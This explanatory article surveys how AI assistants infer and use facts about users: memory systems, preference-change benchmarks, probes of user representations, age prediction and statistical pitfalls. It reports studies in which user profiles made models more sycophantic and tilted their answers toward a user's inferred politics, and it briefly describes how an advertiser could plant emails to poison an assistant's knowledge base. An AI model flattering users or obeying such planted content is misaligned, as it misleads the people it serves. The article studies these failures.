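Suppose the system later produces a second statement, that he messaged ice-cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also with a confidence of 6. It searches the knowledge base for related statements using BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by how many words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. A language model then classifies each result as practically the same as the new statement, similar in topic or unrelated. Depending on the classification, the system skips the new statement, revises the old one or adds a new entry.

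Here the language model reads both statements with their evidence and revises them to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Two occasions in different settings are better evidence of a habit than either alone, but they hardly justify complete confidence. The revised statement also claims more than the earlier ones did. Sending a recipe to a colleague may be a friendly gesture, and neither observation shows that the user is regularly distracted. The system keeps a link to the original observations, so a person could check the claim, but an application that reads only the revised statement will treat a plausible guess as fact.

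Revision can also lower a statement's confidence score when new evidence contradicts it. If the score falls to zero, the statement stays in the knowledge base, but searches no longer return it by default. Users can read, edit, add and delete statements themselves. If they give a thumbs-down to a suggestion from the system's assistant, the system records this as another observation, and a language model determines how much it should count.

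### How accurate were the statements?

To test the system, Shaikh and colleagues asked 18 participants to export their 200 most recent emails. The system went through each inbox in order, and each participant then judged whether 30 statements about themselves were true, ten from each of three versions of the system.

| Version | Statements judged accurate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval or revision | 74% | – |
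| Revision without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 |
| Retrieval and revision | 76% | 0.17 |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, but calibration improved, meaning that stated confidence more closely matched how often the statements proved true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For a statement given a probability of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so a lower score is better.

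The simplest version gave no confidence scores, so the fall from 0.36 to 0.17 shows what happened when the researchers added retrieval to a system that could already revise. Without retrieval, the system could revise only the most recent statements. Shaikh and colleagues suspect this failed because related emails often arrive far apart. For example, a hundred other messages may separate a booking from its cancellation.

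For comparison, giving every statement a probability of 0.5 yields a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the version without retrieval achieved. Giving every statement 0.76, the overall share judged accurate, yields 0.18, almost as good as the full system, but this requires knowing the overall accuracy in advance. The full system's confidence scores were still useful in one respect, because they erred mainly by being too low, and participants judged every statement with the top score to be accurate.

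In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of its statements accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues describe this score as calibrated, although it is no better than assigning every statement a confidence of 0.5. Underconfidence was again the main cause of the poor score. An application that ignored statements below a high confidence threshold would therefore make few mistakes but miss a lot of correct information.

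Both studies drew on a narrow group of participants. Those in the email study had a median age of 26 and mostly came from one academic institution. The screen study recruited the researchers' acquaintances and people those acquaintances knew, because few others would have trusted such a program.

Having participants judge the accuracy of statements about themselves is a bigger problem. One statement marked as correct said that the participant valued their privacy and cared how others used their personal information, which almost anyone would agree with. Psychologists use the term "Barnum effect" for people's readiness to accept vague descriptions as accurate portraits of themselves, as they do with horoscopes. One participant recommended the system as a replacement for zodiac signs, and others likened it to an online personality quiz.

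The researchers could have measured the effect by mixing in statements written about other participants. If people had accepted 60% of those, the 76% acceptance rate for their own would be much less impressive. Comparing the three versions of the system partly avoids this problem, because vague statements should help all of them. When participants ranked the statements, those from the full system won 62% of comparisons, against 46% and 42% for the other two versions.

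People are also poor judges of some of the claims. A participant knows whether they work for a certain company, but may not know whether they put their adviser ahead of everyone else. After seeing emails from delivery services, the system concluded that one participant valued convenience and would pay for it. They may have used those services because they had no car, and their agreement with the statement does not rule that out.

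### Evidence about someone else

One participant found that the system had drawn a statement about their interests from a phishing email and given it a fairly high confidence score. The system had treated a message the participant received as if it reflected something they had done. A reply would be much better evidence about the recipient than an unopened email, which is evidence about its sender.

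Someone could also cause mistakes like this deliberately. For example, an advertiser who knew that an assistant was reading someone's inbox could write messages designed to add a false interest to the knowledge base, which would affect every application that used it. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the system could ask users to confirm anything that seems out of character, or filter manipulative content as email programs filter spam. They do not expect either measure to remove the risk entirely.

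The researchers also told participants to skip any statement that violated their privacy. Participants skipped 7 of the full system's 180 statements, or about 4%, and the audit had let all seven through. The participant with the phishing email skipped three, and another, who was surprised that the system had named their friends, skipped two. A system that watches a screen all day can produce a great many statements, so even a 4% rate could lead to many violations.

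A participant's complaint in the screen study shows why the audit fails. The audit had allowed the system to store inferences about sensitive topics because the participant had discussed those topics with other people. The audit itself generalises from what someone tells their friends to what they would want a program to keep. People often apply different rules to friends and programs, and the participant argued that the program should meet a stricter standard.

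### What ChatGPT remembers

Commercial assistants now keep similar records for many more people. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, instructions that users write for it, their files and connected apps such as Gmail. Some features are limited to certain countries or plans.

ChatGPT writes a saved memory as a separate note when a user asks it to or when it rates a detail as useful. It can also use information from past chats without saving a note. Saved memories last until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as the system updates which ones it treats as helpful. For this reason, in an older help page, OpenAI advises people to use a saved memory for anything they always want ChatGPT to remember.

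OpenAI has gradually moved away from fixed notes. In 2024, ChatGPT relied only on saved memories. In 2025, OpenAI added the first version of a background process it calls "dreaming", which goes through past chats and works out what to remember. The technology site Thurrott reported in June 2026 that a new version, Dreaming V3, was reaching paying users in the United States. It quoted OpenAI as saying that the older saved memories often became stale, could contradict one another and had to be kept up to date by users.

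In a post about the new system, OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday. By Sunday the note is wrong, although nobody has contradicted it. This expiry is easy to detect because the note includes a date, unlike a note that someone prefers short answers.

| What ChatGPT keeps | How it changes | How a user can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The user edits or deletes them | Delete the memory itself; deleting the chat may leave it in place |
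| Information from past chats | ChatGPT updates it automatically | Delete the chat, or turn off the use of chat history, after which OpenAI schedules the information for deletion within 30 days |
| Memory summary | ChatGPT updates it, and the user can correct it | Delete the item; the chat, file or email it came from remains |

The memory summary gives users a general account of what ChatGPT may use, but OpenAI says it can omit details. ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer that uses personal information, but the list may not include everything that influenced the answer. OpenAI mentions no confidence scores in its description of these features, so a user may be unable to tell whether "prefers vegetarian restaurants" comes from a clear statement or from two searches made for a friend.

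To delete something completely from ChatGPT's memory, the user has to remove the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned it, then check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to it but leaves the original source in place. Old chats also remain when someone turns memory off. If they turn it back on, ChatGPT may draw new conclusions from those chats and could repeat an earlier mistake.

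A conclusion can also outlast its evidence, because deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory based on it. Grundy's justifications suggest that a system could record which chats support each memory and reconsider the memory whenever one of those chats is deleted. Temporary chats are a simpler protection because they create no memories unless the user saves them. They are useful for questions that reveal little about the person asking, such as one about a neighbour's illness.

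### Do assistants notice when a preference changes?

Many memory tests check whether an assistant can recall something the user said, and some also check whether it can replace old information with new. LongMemEval (2025) has 500 questions about histories of more than 50 sessions each. According to *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (2026), one of the five abilities LongMemEval covers is handling information that the user later corrected or replaced. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) mainly tests whether memory makes assistants flatter their users, but it includes a similar test. The assistant has access to an older and a newer preference, and another model checks whether it followed the newer one.

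People often change without saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys philosophical discussions in which the assistant answers with further questions. She later becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but she only mentions the new job. If the assistant still replies with questions, it has remembered what she said but failed to infer that her new job changed her preference.

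Li and colleagues' benchmark contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. For each question, a model chooses which of five replies would suit the user best. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. Li and colleagues compare ten benchmarks and say that only theirs includes such replies, which let them distinguish a failure to update from other errors.

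Li and colleagues tested 25 models, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. Scores could fall below chance because the researchers had kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history, so replies that looked sensible for an average person were likely to be wrong.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. Failing to update therefore explains only a small part of the poor performance on this set of questions. It explained a larger share of the errors under a looser filter that let in easier questions, where average accuracy was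 11.9 points higher but 54% of the wrong answers matched the old preference.

A further experiment tested whether the models were overlooking the relevant conversations. For 200 questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. They also tried instructing the models to take notes on these conversations, record any changes, and answer from the notes.

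| Model | Full history | Relevant conversations only | Notes on those conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant material did not help either model. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The models could use a new preference when the user stated it, but often failed to infer it from the event. The notes made the problem worse, probably because a model that fails to recognise that a promotion matters is unlikely to record it.

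Searching the history did not solve the problem either. When the researchers gave models only the ten messages that best matched the question, every model did worse than with the full history. With BM25, the formula that the General User Model uses for its first search, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to 42.2% on changed preferences. BM25 found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of the questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. A message about a promotion shares few words with a question about whether it is better to be liked or respected. Similarly, a scheduling assistant that searched for "Friday meetings" would miss the relevant message if the colleague had only written that her son was starting school.

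The questions have reasonable answers. Three people read the user's messages about the life event and learned the user's old preference. On 52 of 60 questions, at least two of them picked the new preference that the benchmark counts as correct. Their task was easier than the models' in one respect, because they chose between short descriptions of preferences rather than full replies.

However, all the conversations are artificial, and language models decided how each event would change a user. To make the changes more realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Only 17.5% of events met this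 standard, and some of those shifts may be due to inconsistent answers rather than the event.

By contrast, 59% of the questions in the benchmark concern a preference that has changed. An assistant trained to do well on them might revise too readily and discard what it knows about a person whenever they change jobs or move house. For most events in the human study, that would have been a mistake. It would be safer for the assistant to keep the old preference, lower its confidence in it and give more weight to what the person does next.

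A user may also react to the assistant's own conduct, for instance by telling it to stop asking for approval before every calendar change. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such preferences, which can differ between contexts and change over time. The user might want the assistant to move routine meetings without asking but still check before it cancels a call with a client. If the assistant recorded only "dislikes being asked", it would cancel the call without checking.

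## How do conclusions about people change what an agent says and does?

An assistant that has worked out what its user probably wants must then decide what to do. If it infers that he needs a suit for a friend's wedding, it could find a rental shop and tell him at once, ask whether he wants help, or say nothing. The right choice depends on how likely the inference is to be true and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

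### When is a suggestion worth an interruption?

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. The designer assigns a value to offering help and to not offering it, both for when the user wants help and for when they don't. The program should offer help only if doing so has a higher expected value than not doing so.

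Shaikh and colleagues use the same reasoning in Gumbo, the assistant they built on the General User Model. Let p be the probability that a suggestion would help, and B the benefit if it does. C_FP is the cost of a needless interruption (a false positive), and C_FN is the cost of a missed chance to help (a false negative). The two options are then worth:

Interrupting: p × B − (1 − p) × C_FP

Staying silent: −p × C_FN

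Interrupting is worth more when

p > C_FP / (B + C_FN + C_FP)

Suppose finding a suit in time has a benefit of 4, missing the chance has a harm of 1 and a pointless interruption has a harm of 5. The threshold is then 5/(4 + 1 + 5), or 0.5.

| Probability that the suggestion helps | Value of interrupting | Value of staying silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4 | −0.4 | Stay silent |
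| 0.6 | 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 | −0.6 | Interrupt |

A small change in belief reverses the decision here, while a larger change, from 0.6 to 0.95, would not affect it. Errors in the assistant's beliefs about someone therefore do the most harm near the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task. If C_FP rises from 5 to 15, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the agent should wait before making a suggestion with a 0.6 chance of helping. A missed chance to help matters more when the user is in a hurry. If C_FN rises from 1 to 6 instead, the threshold falls to 0.33, and the agent should make a suggestion with a 0.4 chance of helping.

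Horvitz treats asking as a third option, which is usually best when the probability that the user wants help is middling. Suppose a short question lowers the value of the outcome by 1 whether or not the user wants help, so asking is worth 3 if he does and −1 if he does not. With the original values, the assistant should stay silent below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.8, and go ahead without asking above 0.8.

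LookOut came with default values for these numbers. Users could replace them or set the thresholds directly. Gumbo has a language model estimate the costs and benefits from what the knowledge base contains about the user. This saves the user work, but one false statement can affect both estimates. If the knowledge base wrongly records that a user welcomes interruptions while writing, the estimated cost of every interruption will be too low.

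The rule also doesn't account for other suggestions. Shaikh and colleagues found that Gumbo still made too many suggestions, because the tenth in a minute is more annoying than the first, so they limited it to one a minute.

The paper also includes a simple demonstration of how a written conclusion can change an answer. Its first author, rushing to meet a deadline, asked a language model whether it was a good time to watch a film. The model said yes and recommended some. When it could also read his knowledge base, it pointed to the unresolved comments on his draft and the few hours he had left. After the researchers removed everything about the deadline from the knowledge base, the model again said yes. This is a single case, but anyone with access to an agent's written conclusions can run the same test. Researchers need other methods for conclusions that exist only in a model's internal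 activity.

### Conclusions that nobody wrote down

A language model represents each token in a conversation as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer of the network. Researchers can check whether these numbers contain information about the user by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers as input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total reliably separates conversations with older adults from the rest, the numbers contain information about the user's age.

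In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew, so they had language models play those users. After the user's last message, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another characteristic, and trained a probe on the activity at that point. The probes were right in 94% to 98% of conversations not used in training.

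A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test whether the model does, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the activity at the end of the user's message, then pushed the model's activity in the direction those probes had learned for a particular kind of user. For each characteristic they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two answers to each question under opposite settings, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings for 93% to 100% of the questions.

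Some of the changes would have been hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. So the altered representation changed a factual claim as well as the tone and recommendations.

### Did the probes find a user model or only a style of writing?

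The probes' high accuracy has since turned out to be weaker evidence than it seemed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well a much simpler program, without a language model, could predict the user's characteristics from counts of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters in the same conversations.

| Characteristic | Random baseline | Probe in Llama-2-Chat | Wording alone | Altered answers matched to their setting |
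|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% | 97% |

The baseline is the share of the most common category. Garg's program, which used only wording, did about as well as the probes, and slightly better than the second set of them, which Chen and colleagues used to alter the answers. A model told to play a child presumably writes like one, so a program could recognise the label from vocabulary and spelling. Some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the text. When the program was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy on age, gender and status fell to between 76% and 90%.

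The published accuracy can't establish that the model has a representation of its user, because the wording of the conversations revealed the answers. Garg does not conclude that the model has no such representation. A better test would use conversations whose wording does not reveal the characteristic being tested.

The altered answers are separate evidence, which Garg's comparison does not undermine. They show that shifting the model's internal activity in certain directions can make it respond as if the user were older or poorer. But researchers caused these shifts, so the experiment does not show how far the activity moves in those directions during an ordinary conversation.

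Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on real people. Nineteen participants planned a trip, an outfit and an exercise routine with the model, and in some tasks a dashboard showed what the probes had inferred. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The dashboard wrongly showed one man as female while the model was suggesting dresses to him, so the reading matched how the model was treating him.

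Participants could also change the dashboard's settings and have the model answer again. When one participant lowered his status setting, the model's Maldives itinerary went from ten days to eight. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting the gender to male. Participants chose what to try and what to report, so these observations are useful warnings but can't be used to estimate how often such differences occur.

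*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends probing to more characteristics, 13 in all, and to three newer open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, each with seven or eight billion parameters. It compresses the models' internal activity into a smaller "user vector" and finds that probes can read the characteristics from the vector nearly as well as from the full activity. Garg's comparison did not include these models, so it does not show how much of the probes' accuracy comes from wording.

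### Does a profile make an assistant more agreeable?

Most users encounter the effects of a user model when an assistant answers differently because it has access to a summary of their past conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether such information makes models too quick to take the user's side, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

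Thirty-eight students at American colleges sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" They had adapted the accounts from an online forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

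Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a participant's full conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points and come from a statistical model that also accounted for participants' gender and politics.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
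|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile contained no more information than the conversations, but it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the profile's content. A model told to adapt to someone may respond as if that includes taking their side.

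Two other findings suggest that much of the increase in agreement does not come from conclusions about the person. In the two models where the researchers could check, a better understanding of the user's personality was not significantly associated with agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable (by 9 and 15 points) even when the added text consisted of artificial conversations that revealed nothing about any user. The Llama figures need some caution because the model produced nonsense with many of the long texts, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

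Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy that the American government could adopt on topics such as healthcare or immigration, and participants rated how closely the answer matched their own views. Having the conversation history made no significant difference on its own. But when the model could correctly infer a participant's politics, its answers moved towards that participant's views by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The inference itself appears to have changed what the model said, so two people who asked the same neutral question could come away with different ideas of what the options are.

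Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, and GPT 5.1 shows that a profile doesn't always make an assistant more agreeable. The study also used GPT-4o to classify the answers, which matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of the cases they checked. That agreement is high enough to detect a 45-point rise but too low to conclude much from a 2-point rise.

### Does it make the assistant less accurate or more useful?

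A true fact about someone can still spoil an answer if it is irrelevant to the question. Suppose a vegetarian asks how long to grill a steak for her father's birthday. If the assistant recommends mushrooms because it remembers her diet, it hasn't helped her cook the steak.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether models use remembered preferences sensibly. It reports an accuracy gap of 40% to 90% between mainstream models and people, and finds that the mistakes are more pronounced in more capable models. This may be because more capable models are better at finding ways to work remembered details into their answers.

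The memory systems tested in *OP-Bench* (2026) retrieved statements about the user even when none was relevant. The models then gave those statements more attention than the question, even after an adjustment for length. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and is only a rough guide to what determines the answer. Answers produced with memory were also more flattering and more alike across related questions. These are failures to answer the question well, but they do not establish that a profile leads an assistant to get more facts wrong.

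The best evidence on usefulness comes from a randomised trial at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. For a second group, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a description of the user based on a long questionnaire.

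Participants rated both personalised chatbots as clearly more tailored to them than the ordinary one. But they did not come to find the personalised chatbots more useful or competent, or feel closer to them. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the week at much the same rate in every group. People seem to have warmed to the chatbot because they kept using it. Without the ordinary chatbot for comparison, researchers could easily have credited the improvement to personalisation.

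Personalisation did make people less inclined to follow the advice after the first session, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations in the two personalised groups. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that users may find it presumptuous when a chatbot they have just met appears to know them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. As the researchers note, it differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions to personalise, which may account for the result. As in the study of sycophancy, an instruction to adapt to the user had an effect without any information about the user.

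The number of personal details people revealed also rose faster with the chatbot that had memory, although they did not report opening up more. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so another study would need to confirm it. If the result holds, people reveal more to an assistant with memory partly because of how it uses its earlier conclusions about them, and it can then draw new conclusions from what they reveal.

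The trial measured how useful people found the advice, not whether it was good for them. It also covered only one topic for less than a week. A profile may help more with tasks that depend on facts about the user, such as planning meals around an allergy. For general advice, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

### Judging people by their dialect

The way people write can affect an assistant's judgement of them even when the assistant has no profile of them. Linguists study how language affects judgements with the matched-guise method, in which listeners or readers respond to similar content in two varieties of a language. For example, readers might see "I be working late" in African American English and "I usually work late" in standard American English. If they judge the two speakers differently, the dialect is the likely reason.

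In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues applied this method to language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises their main result. The models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a text mentioned that someone was African American, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it. The gap was especially wide in the newer models, which developers had trained with human feedback.

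One plausible reason is that this training taught the models what to say when race comes up but did not remove their associations with dialect. An auditor who asked such a model directly about African Americans would have found few problems.

Those models are now old, but later studies have found similar patterns. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, examined models' housing-related judgements across standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They conclude that models inherit bias based on both the racial identity a variety suggests and its prestige. The problem therefore extends beyond the dialect Hofmann and colleagues studied, to two Nigerian varieties that earlier research of this kind had not covered.

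*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias grows when a model directly compares texts in different dialects. This could matter when a letting agent asks an assistant to rank ten applicants' messages instead of assessing each one separately. However, the study measured which stereotypes models associate with each text and did not test whether the bias affects real decisions.

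The way developers build the models may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites a study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models often gave lower scores to text in the dialect, and were on average about 4% less accurate on it. A language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect, and might also learn to rate text written in it lower.

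An applicant could not correct such a judgement by editing the assistant's memory, because no entry there describes her as unreliable. She might not know that the assistant had judged her. These models used a person's grammar as evidence about character, which it is not. Whether evidence about a group can ever be a fair basis for judging one of its members is a separate question.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

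ChatGPT now officially treats users differently if it concludes that they are under 18. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported on 20 January that OpenAI was introducing a system to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. The rollout in the European Union was to follow within weeks.

OpenAI's age prediction system considers how long an account has existed, when its user is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the user has stated, according to *Our approach to age prediction*. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. These signals are easy to misread. A teacher who opens ChatGPT at four every afternoon to work on school essays might look a lot like a pupil.

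If the system predicts that a user may be a minor, ChatGPT switches the account to a version for teenagers. This version reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and material that promotes extreme dieting. It also limits some features and shows no advertisements. The user can keep using the account.

The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up. It can also change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may lose access to it. OpenAI then emails the user and shows a prompt to verify their age.

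An adult can reverse the decision by giving a company called Persona a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. Once Persona has confirmed a user's age, OpenAI stops making predictions about that account. Users can also email OpenAI to object to its use of their data to predict age. Users with eligible accounts can therefore stop OpenAI from guessing their age from their behaviour, but they must hand over more sensitive information to do so.

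OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate on the page. Complaints would be a poor substitute for one, because an adult whom the system treats as a teenager has a reason to complain, but a 15-year-old whom it treats as an adult has little reason to.

An example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and the system flags 90% of them but also 10% of adults. Among 1,000 users, the results would be as follows.

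| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 90% of minors and 90% of adults, yet half the people it flags are adults. There are nine times as many adults as minors, so 10% of the adults is as many people as 90% of the minors. The proportion depends heavily on how many users are minors. If only 2% were, the same system would flag 18 minors and 98 adults out of every 1,000 users, and 84% of the people it flagged would be adults. If 10% were minors, as before, but the system flagged 5% of adults instead of 10%, a third of the people it flagged would be adults instead of half.

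The company may be right to flag many adults as minors. The rule for interruptions applies here too, with C_FP as the harm of restricting an adult and B + C_FN as the value of protecting a minor instead of missing one. If that value is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(9 + 1), so the company should apply the protections to anyone with more than a 10% chance of being under 18.

How much the decision harms an adult depends on how easily they can undo it. The harm is small for someone who takes a selfie and regains full access the same day, but much greater for someone who has no suitable document or does not want to show their face to an unfamiliar company to keep using an existing account.

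## When does a pattern in people's behaviour suggest the wrong rule?

An agent can record people's behaviour accurately and still learn the wrong rule from it. The people it observes may differ from those it doesn't. Two habits may occur together because something else causes both. Or the agent may extend a sound observation to situations the observation doesn't cover. These errors can all occur before the agent's own choices start to affect what it sees.

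### Who writes to the support desk

Suppose a company has 1,000 users, and 5% of them have trouble with a new feature. Of those, 80% write to the company's support assistant, compared with 2% of satisfied users.

| | Write in | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have trouble | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Satisfied | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Of the 59 messages, 40 (about 68%) report trouble. An assistant that learned only from its inbox would conclude that most users struggle with the feature, although 95% don't. This error is called selection bias, and it arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the rest. It can occur even if every message is true.

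More messages would only make the assistant more certain of a figure that is nearly fourteen times too high. A standard 95% interval for the share reporting trouble runs from 56% to 80% with 59 messages, and from 67% to 69% with 5,900 in the same proportions.

To correct the figure, the assistant has to know how much more likely troubled users are to write. Here they are 40 times more likely, so it should divide the odds in the inbox, 40 to 19, by 40, which gives 1 to 19, or 5%. If it assumed they were only ten times more likely, it would get 17%. The assistant can't tell from the messages which assumption is right. Knowing that the company has 1,000 users only narrows the true share to between 4% and 98%, because at least the 40 who complained had trouble and at least the 19 satisfied writers did not.

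Comparisons over time can be more reliable. If a redesign halves the number of users with trouble and people are as likely to write in as before, complaints also halve, from 40 to 20. The share of messages that report trouble falls only from 68% to 51%, because satisfied users keep writing. Complaints per user are therefore the better measure of the trend, unless something else changes how readily people write in, such as a "report a problem" button added on the same day.

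Selection can also create a pattern that doesn't exist among users as a whole. Suppose half the users are talkative, and talkative and quiet users have trouble equally often. Anyone with trouble still has an 80% chance of writing, but satisfied users have a 4% chance if they are talkative and never write if they are quiet. The inbox again contains 40 complaints and 19 other messages. But all 20 of the quiet users who wrote had trouble, compared with 20 of the 39 talkative ones. The assistant might conclude that talkative people find the feature much easier to use.

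The data that models use to learn about people have the same weakness on a larger scale. Centaur's participants were mostly Western, for example, and African American English is scarce in training text. Suppose 90% of a dataset comes from a country where 80% of people answer an invitation the same day, and 10% comes from an equally populous country where 30% do. In the dataset, 75% of people answer the same day, but the true figure for the two countries together is 55%. A developer who knows each country's population can reweight the records to correct this. Reweighting does not help if the people who left records differ from their neighbours who didn't, as people who post online probably do.

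### Do reminders make people late?

A representative record can still mislead an agent about causes. Suppose an assistant studies all 200 employees of a firm to find out whether reminders help people submit their expenses on time. Half are overloaded. The manager knows who tends to fall behind, so he reminds 80 of the overloaded employees but only 20 of the others.

| | Late after a reminder | Late without a reminder |
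|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Not overloaded | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

People who got a reminder were late more often overall, but less often within each group. Workload is a confounder, a third factor that influences both who gets a reminder and who is late.

The figures the assistant should use depend on its task. If it only has to predict who will be late, a reminder is a useful warning sign. If it has to decide whether to send reminders, it needs to compare people with similar workloads. Statisticians use different notation for the two questions. P(late | reminder) is the share of late submissions among people who got a reminder, here 42%. P(late | do(reminder)) is the share if everyone were sent one. If workload is the only confounder, this is the average of 50% and 10%, or 30%, compared with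 40% if nobody got a reminder.

An assistant with no record of workload can't make this correction, however many employees it studies.

### More information, worse driving

Mistaken causes are a particular problem for agents that learn by imitation. In behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could see, and then acts on its own predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical driving models. One sees only the road, and the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes.

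A model can learn a worse rule when it has more information. Suppose two models learn to drive from recordings of a human driver, and only the first can see an indicator light that comes on when she brakes. The light predicts her braking very well, so the first model learns to brake when the light is on. When this model drives, it brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if it brakes, so it may drive straight at a pedestrian. The second model can't see the light, so it has to learn that the driver brakes for pedestrians.

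A model can predict a driver's actions well by repeating her last one, yet never start to brake when it drives itself. The rule that repeated a participant's last choice had the same flaw, since it never made the switch. A model can learn to repeat the driver's last action even without seeing a brake light, from anything else that reveals that action, such as the car's recent speed or position.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the model's input. In the games, this action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The models given this information needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In *Pong*, the model given the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it had not trained on, but it scored fewer points when it played.

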